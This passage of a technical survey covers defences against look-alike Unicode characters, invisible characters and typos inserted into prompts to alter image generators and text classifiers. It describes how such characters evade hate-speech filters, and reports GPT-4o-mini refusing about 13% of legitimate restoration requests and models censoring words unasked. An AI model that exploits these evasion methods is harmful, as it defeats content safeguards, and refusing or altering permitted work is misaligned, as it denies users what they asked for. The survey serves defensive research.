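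The look-alike table can also merge ordinary English words. "Modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern", so a model that received only skeletons could not tell the two words apart. The Unicode Consortium says that the mappings "should definitely not be used" to normalise identifiers such as user names, and describes the output as a hodgepodge of scripts. A prompt is usually longer than a user name, so it contains more text that the mappings could corrupt.

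A digit in one script can look like a different digit in another. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, so a look-alike table would turn a Bengali speaker's request for four cats into a request for eight. A rule based on numerical value would give the right number. The standard includes a test that flags text with digits from more than one number system, but it doesn't flag a prompt that uses only Bengali digits, and the normaliser must still map those by either appearance or value.

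A prompt normaliser can still borrow entries from the table if it leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits alone. According to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the official table has about 6,565 entries, of which roughly 1,400 map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC alone gives the same result as the table for 766 of these and a different result for 31. paultendo removed both groups and added eight characters missing from the table, leaving a list of 613, small enough for a developer to review by hand. The list is used to reject user names, but its entries could equally be used to replace characters. These counts come from Unicode 16.0. Unlike the normalisation forms, the look-alike table can change between releases, so a developer who trains a model on mapped text should keep using the same version afterwards.

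### Why the order of steps matters

The 31 disagreements arise because NFKC converts characters by identity, while the look-alike table converts them by shape. The clearest case is the long s, ſ, which printers once used in words like "Congreſs". NFKC turns it into s, but the table turns it into f. If the table runs first, "a ſail on the horizon" becomes "a fail on the horizon". A spelling checker would not flag "fail" because it is a correct English word, and a later NFKC step can't restore the s because the ſ is already gone.

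The other 30 are styled versions of capital I (16), zero (seven) and one (seven). For these, the outcome depends on the table as well as the order. NFKC converts the mathematical bold 𝐈 to an ordinary I, but the full table then maps the ordinary I to l. Running NFKC first helps only with a short table that leaves basic Latin characters unchanged.

| Character | Full table alone | NFKC, then full table | NFKC, then short table |
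|---|---|---|---|
| ſ (U+017F) | f | s | s |
| 𝐈 (U+1D408) | l | l | I |
| 𝟏 (U+1D7CF) | l | l | 1 |

For detecting deceptive names, the order is less important. paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* examines how existing software combines the steps. The Chromium browser applies NFD before the table, as the standard prescribes, and the Rust compiler applies NFC. A registration package for the web framework Django looks up characters without normalising them. If someone registers "ſteve", the table alone gives "fteve", so software that compares skeletons would miss the collision with an existing "steve". Software that rejects any name containing a listed character would still stop it. An image generator can't rely on rejection, because it has to produce an image from whichever word results.

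Lower-casing can also interfere with look-alike tables. Ergo, a chat server in the same survey, computes the skeleton first and lower-cases it afterwards, because the reverse order would lose information about appearance. In the prompt about Big Ben, for example, a look-alike table maps the Cyrillic capital В to a Latin B, which lower-casing turns into b. If lower-casing comes first, the В becomes в, which doesn't look like b, and the table can't restore the word. CLIP's tokenizer lower-cases every prompt, so a look-alike table for CLIP has to run before the tokenizer.

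### Flagging mixed scripts instead of rewriting them

A program can also look for suspicious combinations of scripts without changing the text. The Unicode Consortium's standard starts with the set of scripts in which each character occurs and extends these sets for writing systems that normally combine scripts, such as Japanese. The program then takes the intersection of the sets for all characters in a string. If the intersection is empty, the string is mixed-script. For example, "оf" with a Cyrillic о is mixed-script because the о belongs only to Cyrillic and the f only to Latin.

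Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters count as belonging to every script, so the test doesn't flag "Circ1e" with a digit in place of the l, or a "Circle" partly written in mathematical letters. NFKC would replace the mathematical letters with ordinary ones, so the two methods complement each other. A word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes also passes, because its letters all come from one script.

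Checking a prompt for mixed scripts word by word gives very different results from checking it as a whole. In "Α city in bright sunshine", the Greek Α is a word by itself, so a word-by-word check finds one entirely Greek word and several Latin ones, and flags none of them. A check of the whole prompt catches the Α but also flags "a street in Αθήνα", where the user has deliberately written Athens in Greek. Mixing scripts within a word can also be deliberate, as in names like Toys-Я-Us, which the standard mentions.

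To allow for common combinations, the standard defines several levels of strictness. "Highly restrictive" permits Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones. "Moderately restrictive" also permits Latin with one other widely used script, except Greek or Cyrillic. Excluding those two makes sense for user names, since they have so many Latin look-alikes, but it suits image generators poorly. Judged by scripts alone, a Korean ㅇ replacing the o in "of" would pass the highly restrictive level, and an Arabic ه would pass the moderately restrictive one. In Stable Diffusion, both letters had a much stronger effect on pictures of people than the Cyrillic о, which neither level permits alongside Latin.

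Struppek and colleagues suggest building a script detector into the interface of an image generator. The detector could block prompts containing non-Latin characters or warn the user, and a mapping could then replace those characters with ordinary ones. Warning the user seems better, since only the user knows whether a non-Latin character was a mistake. But warnings don't help when one program sends prompts to another without anyone reading them, and frequent warnings would annoy people who mix scripts every day.

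A detector could also consider the surrounding text. The standard gives the example of an internet address whose name imitates "circle" in Cyrillic letters. The name is unremarkable before the Russian ending ".рф", but a browser might warn the user if it appears before ".com". In a prompt, the detector could check the script of the neighbouring words, since a lone Cyrillic letter is more suspicious among English words than in a Russian sentence.

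### Removing invisible characters and accents

Neither NFC nor NFKC deletes a zero-width space, so a normaliser needs a separate step to remove invisible characters. This step should come before the final conversion to NFC, because a zero-width space between an A and a combining ring prevents NFC from joining them into Å. Deleting the space afterwards leaves the A and the ring as separate code points, which the tokenizer may treat differently from the single letter.

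The skeleton algorithm can delete all ignorable characters because nobody reads its output. A prompt normaliser has to be more selective, since Persian and several Indian languages need some of these characters for correct spelling, and emoji rely on them too. The astronaut emoji 👩‍🚀 is a woman and a rocket linked by an invisible joiner, so deleting the joiner would change a request for an astronaut into one for a woman and a rocket.

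The standard's rules for identifiers use context to decide where invisible joiners and non-joiners are allowed. They permit a zero-width non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. Latin letters in ordinary type do not connect, so a program can safely delete the same character from inside the English word "of". Two further rules cover joined consonants in scripts such as Malayalam and Sinhala. The usual Sinhala spelling of Sri Lanka, for example, contains a joiner. A developer would have to add a rule for emoji. Even then, some permitted sequences look the same with and without the invisible character, particularly in Tamil, so an attacker writing in such a script could still hide one.

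A normaliser can remove accents by converting the text to NFD, deleting the combining marks, and converting it back to NFC. This turns ọ and Å, the two Latin letters that a script detector misses, into o and A. It doesn't change ø or ł, because Unicode treats the stroke as part of the letter and provides no decomposition. Applying the rule to all scripts would destroy a lot of legitimate text, because some marks in scripts such as Devanagari, used for Hindi, are vowels. Even a rule limited to Latin letters would merge words in the many languages where accents distinguish them.

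Less drastic checks target marks that no normal writer would use. The standard suggests rejecting strings with the same mark twice in a row, more than four marks in succession, or a mark that makes no visible difference, such as a dot above an i that already has one. These checks would catch a prompt with many accents stacked on one letter, but not the single dot in ọ.

### An early pipeline for English text

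*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) combined several such rules to protect text-only classifiers, mainly ones that detect hate speech. The program runs before the tokenizer and needs no training, so developers handle a new trick by writing another rule.

One rule removes punctuation inserted into words. The program splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each piece, ignoring those at the beginning and end. It leaves a piece unchanged if it contains few such marks or resembles a web address. Otherwise it replaces the marks with spaces and joins the resulting single letters. In the researchers' example, "Th.i.s" becomes "This", although some stray commas elsewhere in the sentence remain.

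For look-alike characters, the program uses hand-written lists that map Unicode characters to keyboard characters. The lists include accented letters, so "augméņteD" becomes "augmented". A final rule restores letters that users have replaced with punctuation in offensive words, using a list of commonly censored words.

The researchers tested the program on five hate-speech classifiers that earlier work had already trained on deliberately difficult examples. These are the scores of one of them on a set of 4,120 texts, where it scored 81.1 without any alterations:

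| Alteration | Score on altered text | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 49.0 | 81.1 |
| Decorative fonts | 51.1 | 80.0 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 58.1 | 80.0 |
| Inserted punctuation | 49.2 | 63.4 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as @ for a | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| Typing errors | 59.9 | 60.3 |

The program recovers nearly everything when it can reverse a change exactly. Keyboard look-alikes are harder because @ and 7 also have legitimate uses, so the program does not change them. The score on unaltered text barely changed (from 81.1 to 81.2), but all the data was in English, so the test did not measure how the rules affect other languages.

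Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write hateful texts that would get past the classifiers, and gave them the program's code halfway through the session. On the resulting 98 texts, normalisation raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the texts used typing errors and keyboard look-alikes, which the program did not cover.

The scores are weak evidence about image generators, but the exact reversals also work for them, because the generator then receives the original prompt. Replacing accented letters would do more harm in an image generator than in an English hate-speech filter, since the spelling of a place or a dish can help determine what the picture should show.

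### Which of the five look-alikes each method restores

Struppek and colleagues inserted five look-alikes of the letter o into prompts for Stable Diffusion. They did not test the Unicode methods on these characters, but the rules are explicit enough to apply by hand. The table below shows the results, which are derived from the rules and not from an experiment. "Mark removal" means the three steps for removing accents, and the last column shows the result of applying the official look-alike table after NFD.

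| Inserted character | Code point | NFC | NFKC | Mark removal | Official look-alike table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek ο | U+03BF | no change | no change | no change | **o** |
| Cyrillic о | U+043E | no change | no change | no change | **o** |
| Arabic ه | U+0647 | no change | no change | no change | **o** |
| Korean ㅇ | U+3147 | no change | U+110B, another Korean code point | no change | U+110B |
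| ọ, scored as African | U+1ECD | no change | no change | **o** | o + dot below |

Struppek and colleagues give the code point for ọ and call the Greek letter an omicron. The other code points are for the letters as people normally type them. For the Arabic and Korean letters, the last column follows earlier releases of the look-alike table. Entries can change, so a developer should check these two entries in the release they use.

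NFC and NFKC restore none of the five characters. The official table restores three, and mark removal restores ọ. The two characters that the official table does not restore had the largest effect on Stable Diffusion's pictures of people. The Cyrillic о, a standard example in work on deceptive internet addresses, had the smallest effect. A table designed around what deceives human readers is therefore a poor guide to which characters affect an image generator.

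Restoring all five would require mark removal, the relevant entries from the official table, and an additional entry for the Korean letter. The effect of that last entry again depends on the order of the steps. In NFC, a complete Korean syllable such as 아 is a single code point, so an entry that maps an isolated ㅇ (U+3147) to o does not affect the syllable. NFKC turns the isolated letter into U+110B, so a developer might add an entry for that code point too. But in NFD, the syllable 아 also begins with U+110B. The skeleton algorithm applies its table to decomposed text, and a program that did the same with the new entry would put a Latin o into every Korean syllable that starts with this letter.

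## Mapping altered words to a standard word

A look-alike table replaces characters without using the word around them, so it gives no way to decide whether the 7 in "7own" stands for a t. It also can't repair a typing error like "aut", because all the letters are ordinary. The rule-based program by Bitton and colleagues recovered almost nothing from either kind of alteration. Methods that use whole words or sentences can repair more of this damage, but they can also change the writer's meaning in more ways.

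### Grouping words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues built their defence for text-only classifiers. They assume an attacker may make one edit to every word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two adjacent letters, but may not change the first or last character. These rules still allow 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable", far too many to include in training.

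The method groups words that an attacker could make indistinguishable into one cluster and gives the classifier only the cluster, without trying to guess the original word. In the researchers' five-word example, "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", and "aet" from "at" or "abet". By the same rule, "abot" could come from "abet" or "about", and "abrut" from "about" or "abrupt".

An ambiguous typo goes to the cluster of the most frequent word it could come from, so "aet" counts as "at". The table shows how many encodings an attacker can then produce from each word, assuming "at" and "about" are the most frequent of the five and "abet" is the rarest.

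| Clusters | at | aunt | abet | about | abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every word separate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Putting all five words in a single cluster maximises stability. Giving each word its own cluster maximises fidelity but leaves three of the five words vulnerable to typos. With two clusters, "at" and "about" remain distinct, and typos can change the encoding only for the rare word "abet".

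To find such compromises among 100,000 words, Jones and colleagues turned both aims into numbers. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of the word w and n(w) the number of encodings an attacker can produce from it, as in the table. The stability of a clustering C is

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) n(w).

For fidelity, each word has its own direction v(w) in a vector space, and μ(w) is the average of the vectors in its cluster, weighted by frequency:

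Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the loss of fidelity is 2pq/(p + q). Merging two words that each occur 1,000 times in a million gives a loss of 1,000, while merging one of them with a word that occurs once gives a loss of only about 2. The program starts with every word in its own cluster. It then repeatedly makes the merger that most increases γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C), until no merger increases it. The researchers set γ to 0.3, which favours stability.

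They combined the clusters with BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, and tested the result on six tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. These are the average accuracies:

| System | Unaltered text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Clusters with maximum stability, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
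| Compromise clusters, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The accuracy figures for the clusters are true worst cases. Most texts have only a few possible encodings, so the researchers could try them all, and they counted a text as correct only if the classifier was right every time. For the typo corrector, they could search only a small sample of the possible attacks, so its true worst-case accuracy is probably below 35.3%. On unaltered text, the clusters lowered accuracy by about ten points and the typo corrector lowered it by eight.

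The guarantee covers only the edits that the researchers specified. It doesn't cover "Th movie as miserable", because the outer letters have changed. It also doesn't cover the Greek Α in "Α city in bright sunshine", since a one-letter word has no inner letters to edit, or a Cyrillic о at the start of "of". If a string isn't a possible typo of any word in the vocabulary, the system replaces it with a placeholder for unknown words. Replacing the stray Α would remove the Greek cue and only an article, but in "a street in Αθήνα" the same step would remove the city's name.

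A developer can specify a different set of edits and build new clusters for it. If attackers can only scramble the inner letters of words, a word's first letter, last letter and alphabetized inner letters identify its cluster exactly. In a test with these clusters, accuracy was 81.4% with or without an attack, while the accuracy of BERT alone fell to 15.7% under attack.

The clusters would work poorly with an existing image generator. Every word in a cluster is replaced by the cluster's most frequent member, so with the two clusters in the example, "my aunt in the garden" would become "my at in the garden". A classifier trained on such text can often still classify it correctly, but an image generator would receive a prompt that no longer mentions an aunt.

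### Choosing the likeliest original word

In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) instead try to recover the original sentence, again testing only on text. Their program compares each altered word with the entries in BERT's dictionary by adding up the edits that separate them. In one version, replacing a character with a similar-looking one adds less to the total than other edits.

To set these costs, the researchers drew 30,000 Unicode characters as small bitmaps and compared them with the 26 letters and ten digits. They tried each letter in upper and lower case, at five sizes and in eight orientations, and kept the best match. If S is the share of matching black pixels,

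cost = max(0, min(1, 3 × (0.8 − S))).

Replacing a character with a letter it matches at 80% or more carries no penalty. The penalty is 0.3 at a 70% match and reaches its maximum of 1 below about 47%. This works much like a look-alike table, except that nobody has to list the pairs and a poor match counts for less than a good one.

The program converts a candidate's total edit distance d into a weight of e^(−d), so closer candidates become more probable. BERT then estimates how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, and the program multiplies the two values. It does this about twice for each position, because a better guess for one word improves the context for its neighbours.

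Context can also outweigh the letters. Suppose someone asks for "a cat on the motorway" and types a look-alike of t that matches at 70%. The edit distance is 0.3 to "cat" and 1 to "car", which gives weights of 0.74 and 0.37. If BERT assigns "car" nine times the probability of "cat" in this context (an invented figure), multiplying the weights by the probabilities favours "car" by more than four to one. People often use image generators for improbable scenes, and this method is most likely to replace the words that make a scene improbable.

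On sentences altered with look-alike characters, the version with glyph costs scored 0.83 on MoverScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. An ordinary spelling checker scored 0.39 and a corrector trained on typing errors scored 0.26. The attack chose characters by their Unicode names, independently of the pixel comparison the defence uses. Across nine kinds of alteration, the version with glyph costs performed about as well as 27 crowd workers who restored sentences by hand.

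When BERT-Defense, Keller and colleagues' program, fails, its output often still reads well. The version without glyph costs turned "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" into "a large dog running in some grass", losing one of the two dogs. A heavily altered headline about China giving regulators access became "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The spelling checker's failures were easier to spot because it left nonsense words in place. BERT-Defense also introduced a few errors into clean sentences, and it took eight seconds per sentence on the researchers' desktop computer.

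### Asking a language model to restore the text

Large language models offer a way to handle look-alikes that nobody has listed yet. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) found new look-alikes every year from 2009 to 2022 in a collection of offensive tweets. A table listing only one year's look-alikes would therefore have missed some of the next year's.

Two methods were tested on text. In the fill-in-the-blank method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and a language model fills in the missing letters using the remaining text, so it need not have seen the look-alike before. In the direct method, the model receives the altered text and selects which characters to replace. Both prompts include a few worked examples.

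To create altered tweets with known originals, the researchers collected 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words from real offensive tweets and inserted them into a different set of tweets, which produced 29,846 altered texts. They set some aside to develop the prompts and compared the restored versions of the other 28,746 with the originals. They also tested the methods on 700 real tweets that people had restored by hand. The table shows the average cosine similarity, where 1 is the maximum.

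| Method | Inserted look-alikes | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Unidecode, a program with fixed replacements | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fill in the blank | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The fill-in-the-blank method discards evidence that the direct method can use. In 172 of the disguised spellings, every letter was a look-alike, so only underscores remained. A prompt for "a street in Αθήνα" would also become "a street in _____", and the wrong city, "Paris", would fit the blank because it has five letters too. If the program follows Unicode's classification of scripts, it also leaves ọ and Å unchanged, because both count as Latin.

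GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B are small models from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But a general language model is not always the best tool. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared five ways of restoring sentences from real phishing emails. A character-level version of BERT trained on such emails restored 99.8% of the words, compared with 89.1% for a spelling checker, 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 55.2% for a look-alike table. On the full dataset, which also included artificial alterations, GPT-4o-mini refused about 13% of the requests because of their content.

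The specialised model depends heavily on its training examples. When Lee and colleagues trained it on only 1% of their artificially altered sentences, it restored 53% of the words in other such sentences. Even with more training, it sometimes got easy words wrong, for example turning "Bîtcoin" into "rktcoin". A developer of an image generator would need a large collection of altered prompts and their originals to train a similar model.

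### What a similarity score hides

Even a high cosine similarity, such as 0.96, does not show which words are wrong. Suppose a restorer changes "cop" to "cup" in the prompt "a photo of an old cop standing in the rain". If the vectors simply count words, nine of the ten match and the similarity is 0.9, but the picture no longer includes a police officer. An average over thousands of texts also can't distinguish many harmless errors from a few serious ones.

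In the phishing study, GPT-4o mini scored 0.93 on the real emails by BLEU, which compares short sequences of characters, but only 0.72 by word accuracy. Part of this gap arises because one missing word shifts every later word out of position, so correctly restored words can count as errors. But the model also made real errors. It restored a threat that began "i have started tracking your internet activities" as "i have started taking about internet activities", which keeps most of the wording but loses the meaning.

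Cooper and colleagues also report that tweets restored by the direct method were, on average, 1.03 single-character edits away from the original. On these tweets, their four hate-speech detectors scored within 0.02 of their results on human-restored text. The remaining errors may affect an image generator more, since a single Greek or Korean letter was enough to change the pictures in Struppek and colleagues' experiments.

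All 28,746 test tweets were in English and contained at least one altered word, so the scores don't measure how often the models would damage a prompt that mixes scripts on purpose. Besides misreading letters, both models sometimes censored swear words without being told to, and GPT-4o-mini replaced some look-alikes of c with an asterisk.

### When the rewriter adds its own associations

A model that can infer a censored letter from context can also infer things the user never wrote, which is a more serious problem. Prompt revision often adds such content in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Urman and colleagues tested these models with 280 everyday situations in 31 combinations of language and place.

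DALL-E 3, for example, rewrote "an opposition politician in Australia" to include the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. It described a person doing sports in Egypt as running along the Nile with pyramids in the background. Whatever the subject, 77% to 96% of the revised prompts for the Swiss and Nordic settings contained at least one of ten typical words, such as "snow" or "chalet".

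A stereotyped picture could still come from the image model rather than the added words. To separate these causes, the researchers tested two models without a rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, on both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with the same settings.

With revised prompts, automatic descriptions of the pictures differed more from descriptions of pictures whose prompts named no country. This held for all four countries in FLUX.2 and for all but India in SDXL Lightning. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after revision, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones in the British pictures. For India, the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Only the text differed within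 each comparison, so the revision must have caused the change.

The main test covered four countries, English prompts and one revision model. A smaller test with Switzerland separated the effect of revision from that of the prompt's language, and revision again added imagery such as fondue and lederhosen. All these prompts named a place, and the revision model was free to elaborate on it. The experiment does not measure how much bias a model would add if asked only to repair characters.

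A system can add associations even if it never writes out a new prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied generators that use a language model to process the prompt, such as Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*. The language model receives a standing instruction (a system prompt) along with the user's words. When they removed this instruction, neutral prompts such as "A botanist" became less strongly associated with gender in the text vectors. The cosine similarity to the original prompt changed by at most 0.01, so that score would not have revealed the difference.

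Park and colleagues also found more demographic skew in the four generators of this kind than in four others. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the generators differ in much more than their text encoders. Removing the instruction changes only one thing, and the result is closer to what a developer needs to know.

### Restoring characters without rephrasing

Restoring a prompt means replacing damaged characters while keeping the user's words and their order, whereas rephrasing allows a model to choose new words and add or drop details. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) gives a restoration instruction for a text-only corrector, which tells the model to fix look-alike and reordered characters and otherwise to "return the original text unchanged".

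Models don't always follow instructions, so a developer could also use an ordinary program to compare the model's output with the user's text. The program would accept only the removal of stray invisible characters and swaps between look-alike characters, perhaps using glyph costs like those in BERT-Defense. If it found any other change, it would keep the user's text. It would allow a restored "Big Ben" but not an added koala or a missing dog. It would still accept the change from the Russian сор to the English "cop", and it would reject the correction of "aut" to "aunt" because that inserts a letter.

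A language model also doesn't guarantee that it will map two variants of a word to the same form. It may correct one disguised spelling of "actress" and miss another, so the two prompts still produce different pictures. Jones and colleagues raise this objection to typo correctors in general. Measuring such a system's worst-case performance would require trying every possible alteration, which is impractical. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains CLIP's text encoder to tolerate altered captions, which avoids the rewriting step but doesn't produce a canonical form.

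Some evidence from multimodal models suggests that correcting misspelled prompts helps. In *Multimodal LLM-Guided Semantic Correction in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2025), a multimodal model revises the prompt during image generation. This noticeably improved scores for misspelled prompts on HPSv2, an automatic measure of image quality. It helped less with rare words and with long descriptions, where the revised prompt could oversimplify or misrepresent the request. The method also rephrases prompts, so the gain can't be credited to spelling correction alone.

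Sometimes the user wants the misspelling. *Imag-Eval* (2026) includes prompts that ask for an image containing text with a specified typo. Image generators handled these much worse than correctly spelled text, and in 30% of cases they produced a different misspelling from the one requested. A spelling corrector placed before the generator would make such requests impossible to fulfil. Leaving quoted text unchanged would protect them, but would also let through any look-alike characters that an attacker placed there.

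## Converting scripts and spelling variants, and what is lost

Many script and spelling variants are legitimate. A Serbian newspaper may print a sentence in Cyrillic and publish it online in Latin letters, and an Urdu speaker may type the Arabic version of a letter because their keyboard lacks the Urdu one. The meaning stays the same, but the model receives different code points and may respond differently. A normaliser can convert text to one variant of each letter, one script for each language, or Latin letters for everything. Conversions that cover more text tend to lose more information.

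### Variants of one letter in the Arabic script

Dozens of languages use the Arabic script, and many have adapted it by adding dots or marks to its basic shapes. Unicode often gives the adapted letters their own code points. The letter yeh, for example, is normally U+064A in Arabic and U+06CC in Persian and Urdu. The two look identical in the middle of a word, but at the end only the Arabic letter has two dots below it.

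*Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) lists six encodings of رئيس, the Arabic word for "leader". Four look identical, and the other two differ only by extra dots. NFC converts only one of the five variants to the standard spelling. For the rest, the researchers wrote separate rules for each language. In Urdu, Persian and Kashmiri text, the rules replace U+064A with U+06CC, while in Uyghur, Sindhi and Malay text they do the reverse. A normaliser therefore has to identify the language first, which can be difficult in a prompt of three or four words.

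A wrong guess about a text's language can merge words. The Arabic name علي (Ali) and the word على ("on") differ only in their last letter. The Urdu rules turn both letters into U+06CC, so both words become علی. This does no harm in Urdu, which doesn't use the distinction, but it would make an Arabic request for a portrait of Ali ambiguous.

Letter substitutions are common in languages with few speakers or little software support. *Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities* (2023) deals with languages such as Kurdish, Kashmiri and Gilaki, whose speakers often use the letters of a dominant neighbouring language, notably Persian or Arabic. *Beyond Arabic* (2023), which describes software for converting such text, reports that the literature on language processing doesn't cover the problem for Kashmiri or Uyghur, and that Unicode committee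 documents are the only reliable source.

Doctor and colleagues trained simple text-only language models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, with and without normalisation, and compared how well the models predicted other articles, using 100 random splits of the data. In Malay, where the rules changed 71% of lines, cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) fell by up to 3.5% for models that predict whole words. In Urdu, where the rules changed only 0.2% of lines, it fell by about 0.1%. Sindhi word models improved by up to 1.3%, but one of the Sindhi models that predict single characters became slightly worse.

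The gains are small, and they come from more consistent training text. The researchers excluded from the test data every sentence that the rules would change, so the experiment doesn't show how much normalising a user's prompt would help an already trained model. An image generator could do worse if most of its training captions contain the variant that normalisation removes. No multimodal study appears to have tested this.

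### Two scripts for one language

Serbian has 30 Cyrillic letters, each of which corresponds to one Latin letter or a pair such as *nj* for њ. Converting Cyrillic to Latin therefore requires no judgement, but converting back sometimes does. In *injekcija* ("injection"), the n and the j are separate letters, so the Cyrillic spelling is инјекција, not ињекција. Without a record of which words were originally in Latin letters, a program may also turn "Windows" into "Wиндоwс". Unicode has single characters for the Latin pairs, such as ǌ, which would preserve the difference between њ and нј, but people rarely type them, and NFKC splits them into two letters.

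Chinese conversion is harder. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. Most characters have one counterpart, but the simplification merged some that were distinct. Traditional Chinese uses 麵 for noodles and 面 for a face, while Simplified Chinese uses 面 for both. A program that converts 一碗面 ("a bowl of noodles") to Traditional has to choose 麵 from the context, because keeping 面 would change the meaning to "a bowl of face". Converting to Simplified also has exceptions, such as 乾, which becomes 干 when it means "dry" but remains 乾 in the name of the Qianlong Emperor.

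Mainland China and Taiwan also have different words for some things. A computer mouse is 鼠标 on the Mainland and 滑鼠 in Taiwan. Converting 鼠标 character by character gives 鼠標, which is in Traditional characters but still isn't the word used in Taiwan.

In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 text-only language models definitions of 110 terms that differ between Mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the word. Ten of the models gave the right regional word more often when asked in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional. On average, the models repeatedly gave the Mainland word for 37.5 terms when asked in Traditional Chinese, but the Taiwanese word for only 4.4 when asked in Simplified. One model, Qwen-1.5, recognised a pineapple from a definition in Simplified Chinese but called it a papaya when the definition was in Traditional. Converting the question to Simplified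 might help such a model recognise the fruit, but a Taiwanese user would then probably get the Mainland word for it.

Lyu and colleagues isolated the effect of script more cleanly in a second experiment, which asked models to choose an employee from a list of names. When the lists contained different names from the two regions, most models preferred Taiwanese names. But when the list consisted of three names, each in both scripts, most models preferred the Simplified versions. The script is unrelated to a person's qualifications, so this is a spurious correlation like the one involving the Greek letter in the city prompt. Converting the list to one script would remove it, because the two versions of each name would become the same string. The models would still prefer particular surnames, which partly explains why they favoured Taiwanese names when the lists contained different names.

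For multimodal models, the closest evidence is *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, which gave ten models 375 picture questions in each of Punjabi's three scripts. Its authors say that Serbian and Chinese still need similar tests. These are the accuracies of four of the models, none of them current:

| Model | Gurmukhi, the usual script in India | Shahmukhi, the Arabic-based script in Pakistan | Latin |
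|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 88.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 62.1% | 45.9% | 60.3% |

The study did not test conversion as a remedy, but its figures put an upper limit on how much it could help. Converting Shahmukhi questions perfectly into Gurmukhi would raise Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on them from 84.8% to 91.4%, because the model would receive exactly the Gurmukhi questions. Converting them to Latin letters would raise it by only one point. Eight of the ten models did best in Gurmukhi, so Latin isn't automatically the best script to convert to. A real converter would do worse, since it would have to guess the short vowels that Shahmukhi normally omits.

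Converting the script can also replace one association with another. In an example from the same study, GPT-4o focused on Sikh features of a festival picture when the question was in Gurmukhi, and on Islamic features when it was in Shahmukhi. Converting every question to Gurmukhi would make the answers consistent, but they might then all focus on Sikh features.

### Writing everything in Latin letters

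Transliteration spells a word from one script in the letters of another. It can bring every language into a single script, but words that are easy to tell apart in the original often end up spelled the same. The Japanese words for bridge (橋) and chopsticks (箸) both become "hashi". The Greek word for water, νερό, becomes "nero", which is also the name of a Roman emperor and the Italian word for black. A program that doesn't check the language can make worse mistakes. Unidecode, the fixed-replacement program in Cooper and colleagues' test, replaces Chinese characters with their Mandarin pronunciation, so the Japanese name for Tokyo, 東京, becomes "Dong Jing".

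The conversions differ in how much a program could recover afterwards:

| Conversion | Result | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic yeh to Persian yeh, in purely Urdu text | always one form | not needed, since Urdu makes no distinction |
| Serbian Cyrillic to Latin | always one form | sometimes ambiguous, as with *nj* |
| Traditional to Simplified Chinese | nearly always one form | ambiguous for merged characters such as 面 |
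| Japanese to Latin | depends on how the word is pronounced | often ambiguous, as with "hashi" |

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used transliterated names for Indian objects such as the mridangam, a drum, because image generators have little or no support for the local scripts. DALL-E 3 expanded the short prompts into detailed English descriptions, which the researchers also gave to Stable Diffusion. They did not compare the results with those from prompts in the original scripts, so the study doesn't show how much transliteration helps. Even a rough transliteration could be an improvement where a generator's pictures for Hindi are unrelated to the text, as with the T5 system in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*.

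Evidence from text-only models is mixed. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* cites a study of health enquiries in India, in which performance fell by 5 to 12 points when Hindi and Urdu queries were written in Latin letters. *RomanLens* (2025) found that language models often form a Latin-letter version of a word internally before they produce it in its own script, although not in Chinese. This fits the idea that Latin spellings act as a bridge between languages inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model understands Latin-letter prompts better, because the experiment examined the words that models produce.

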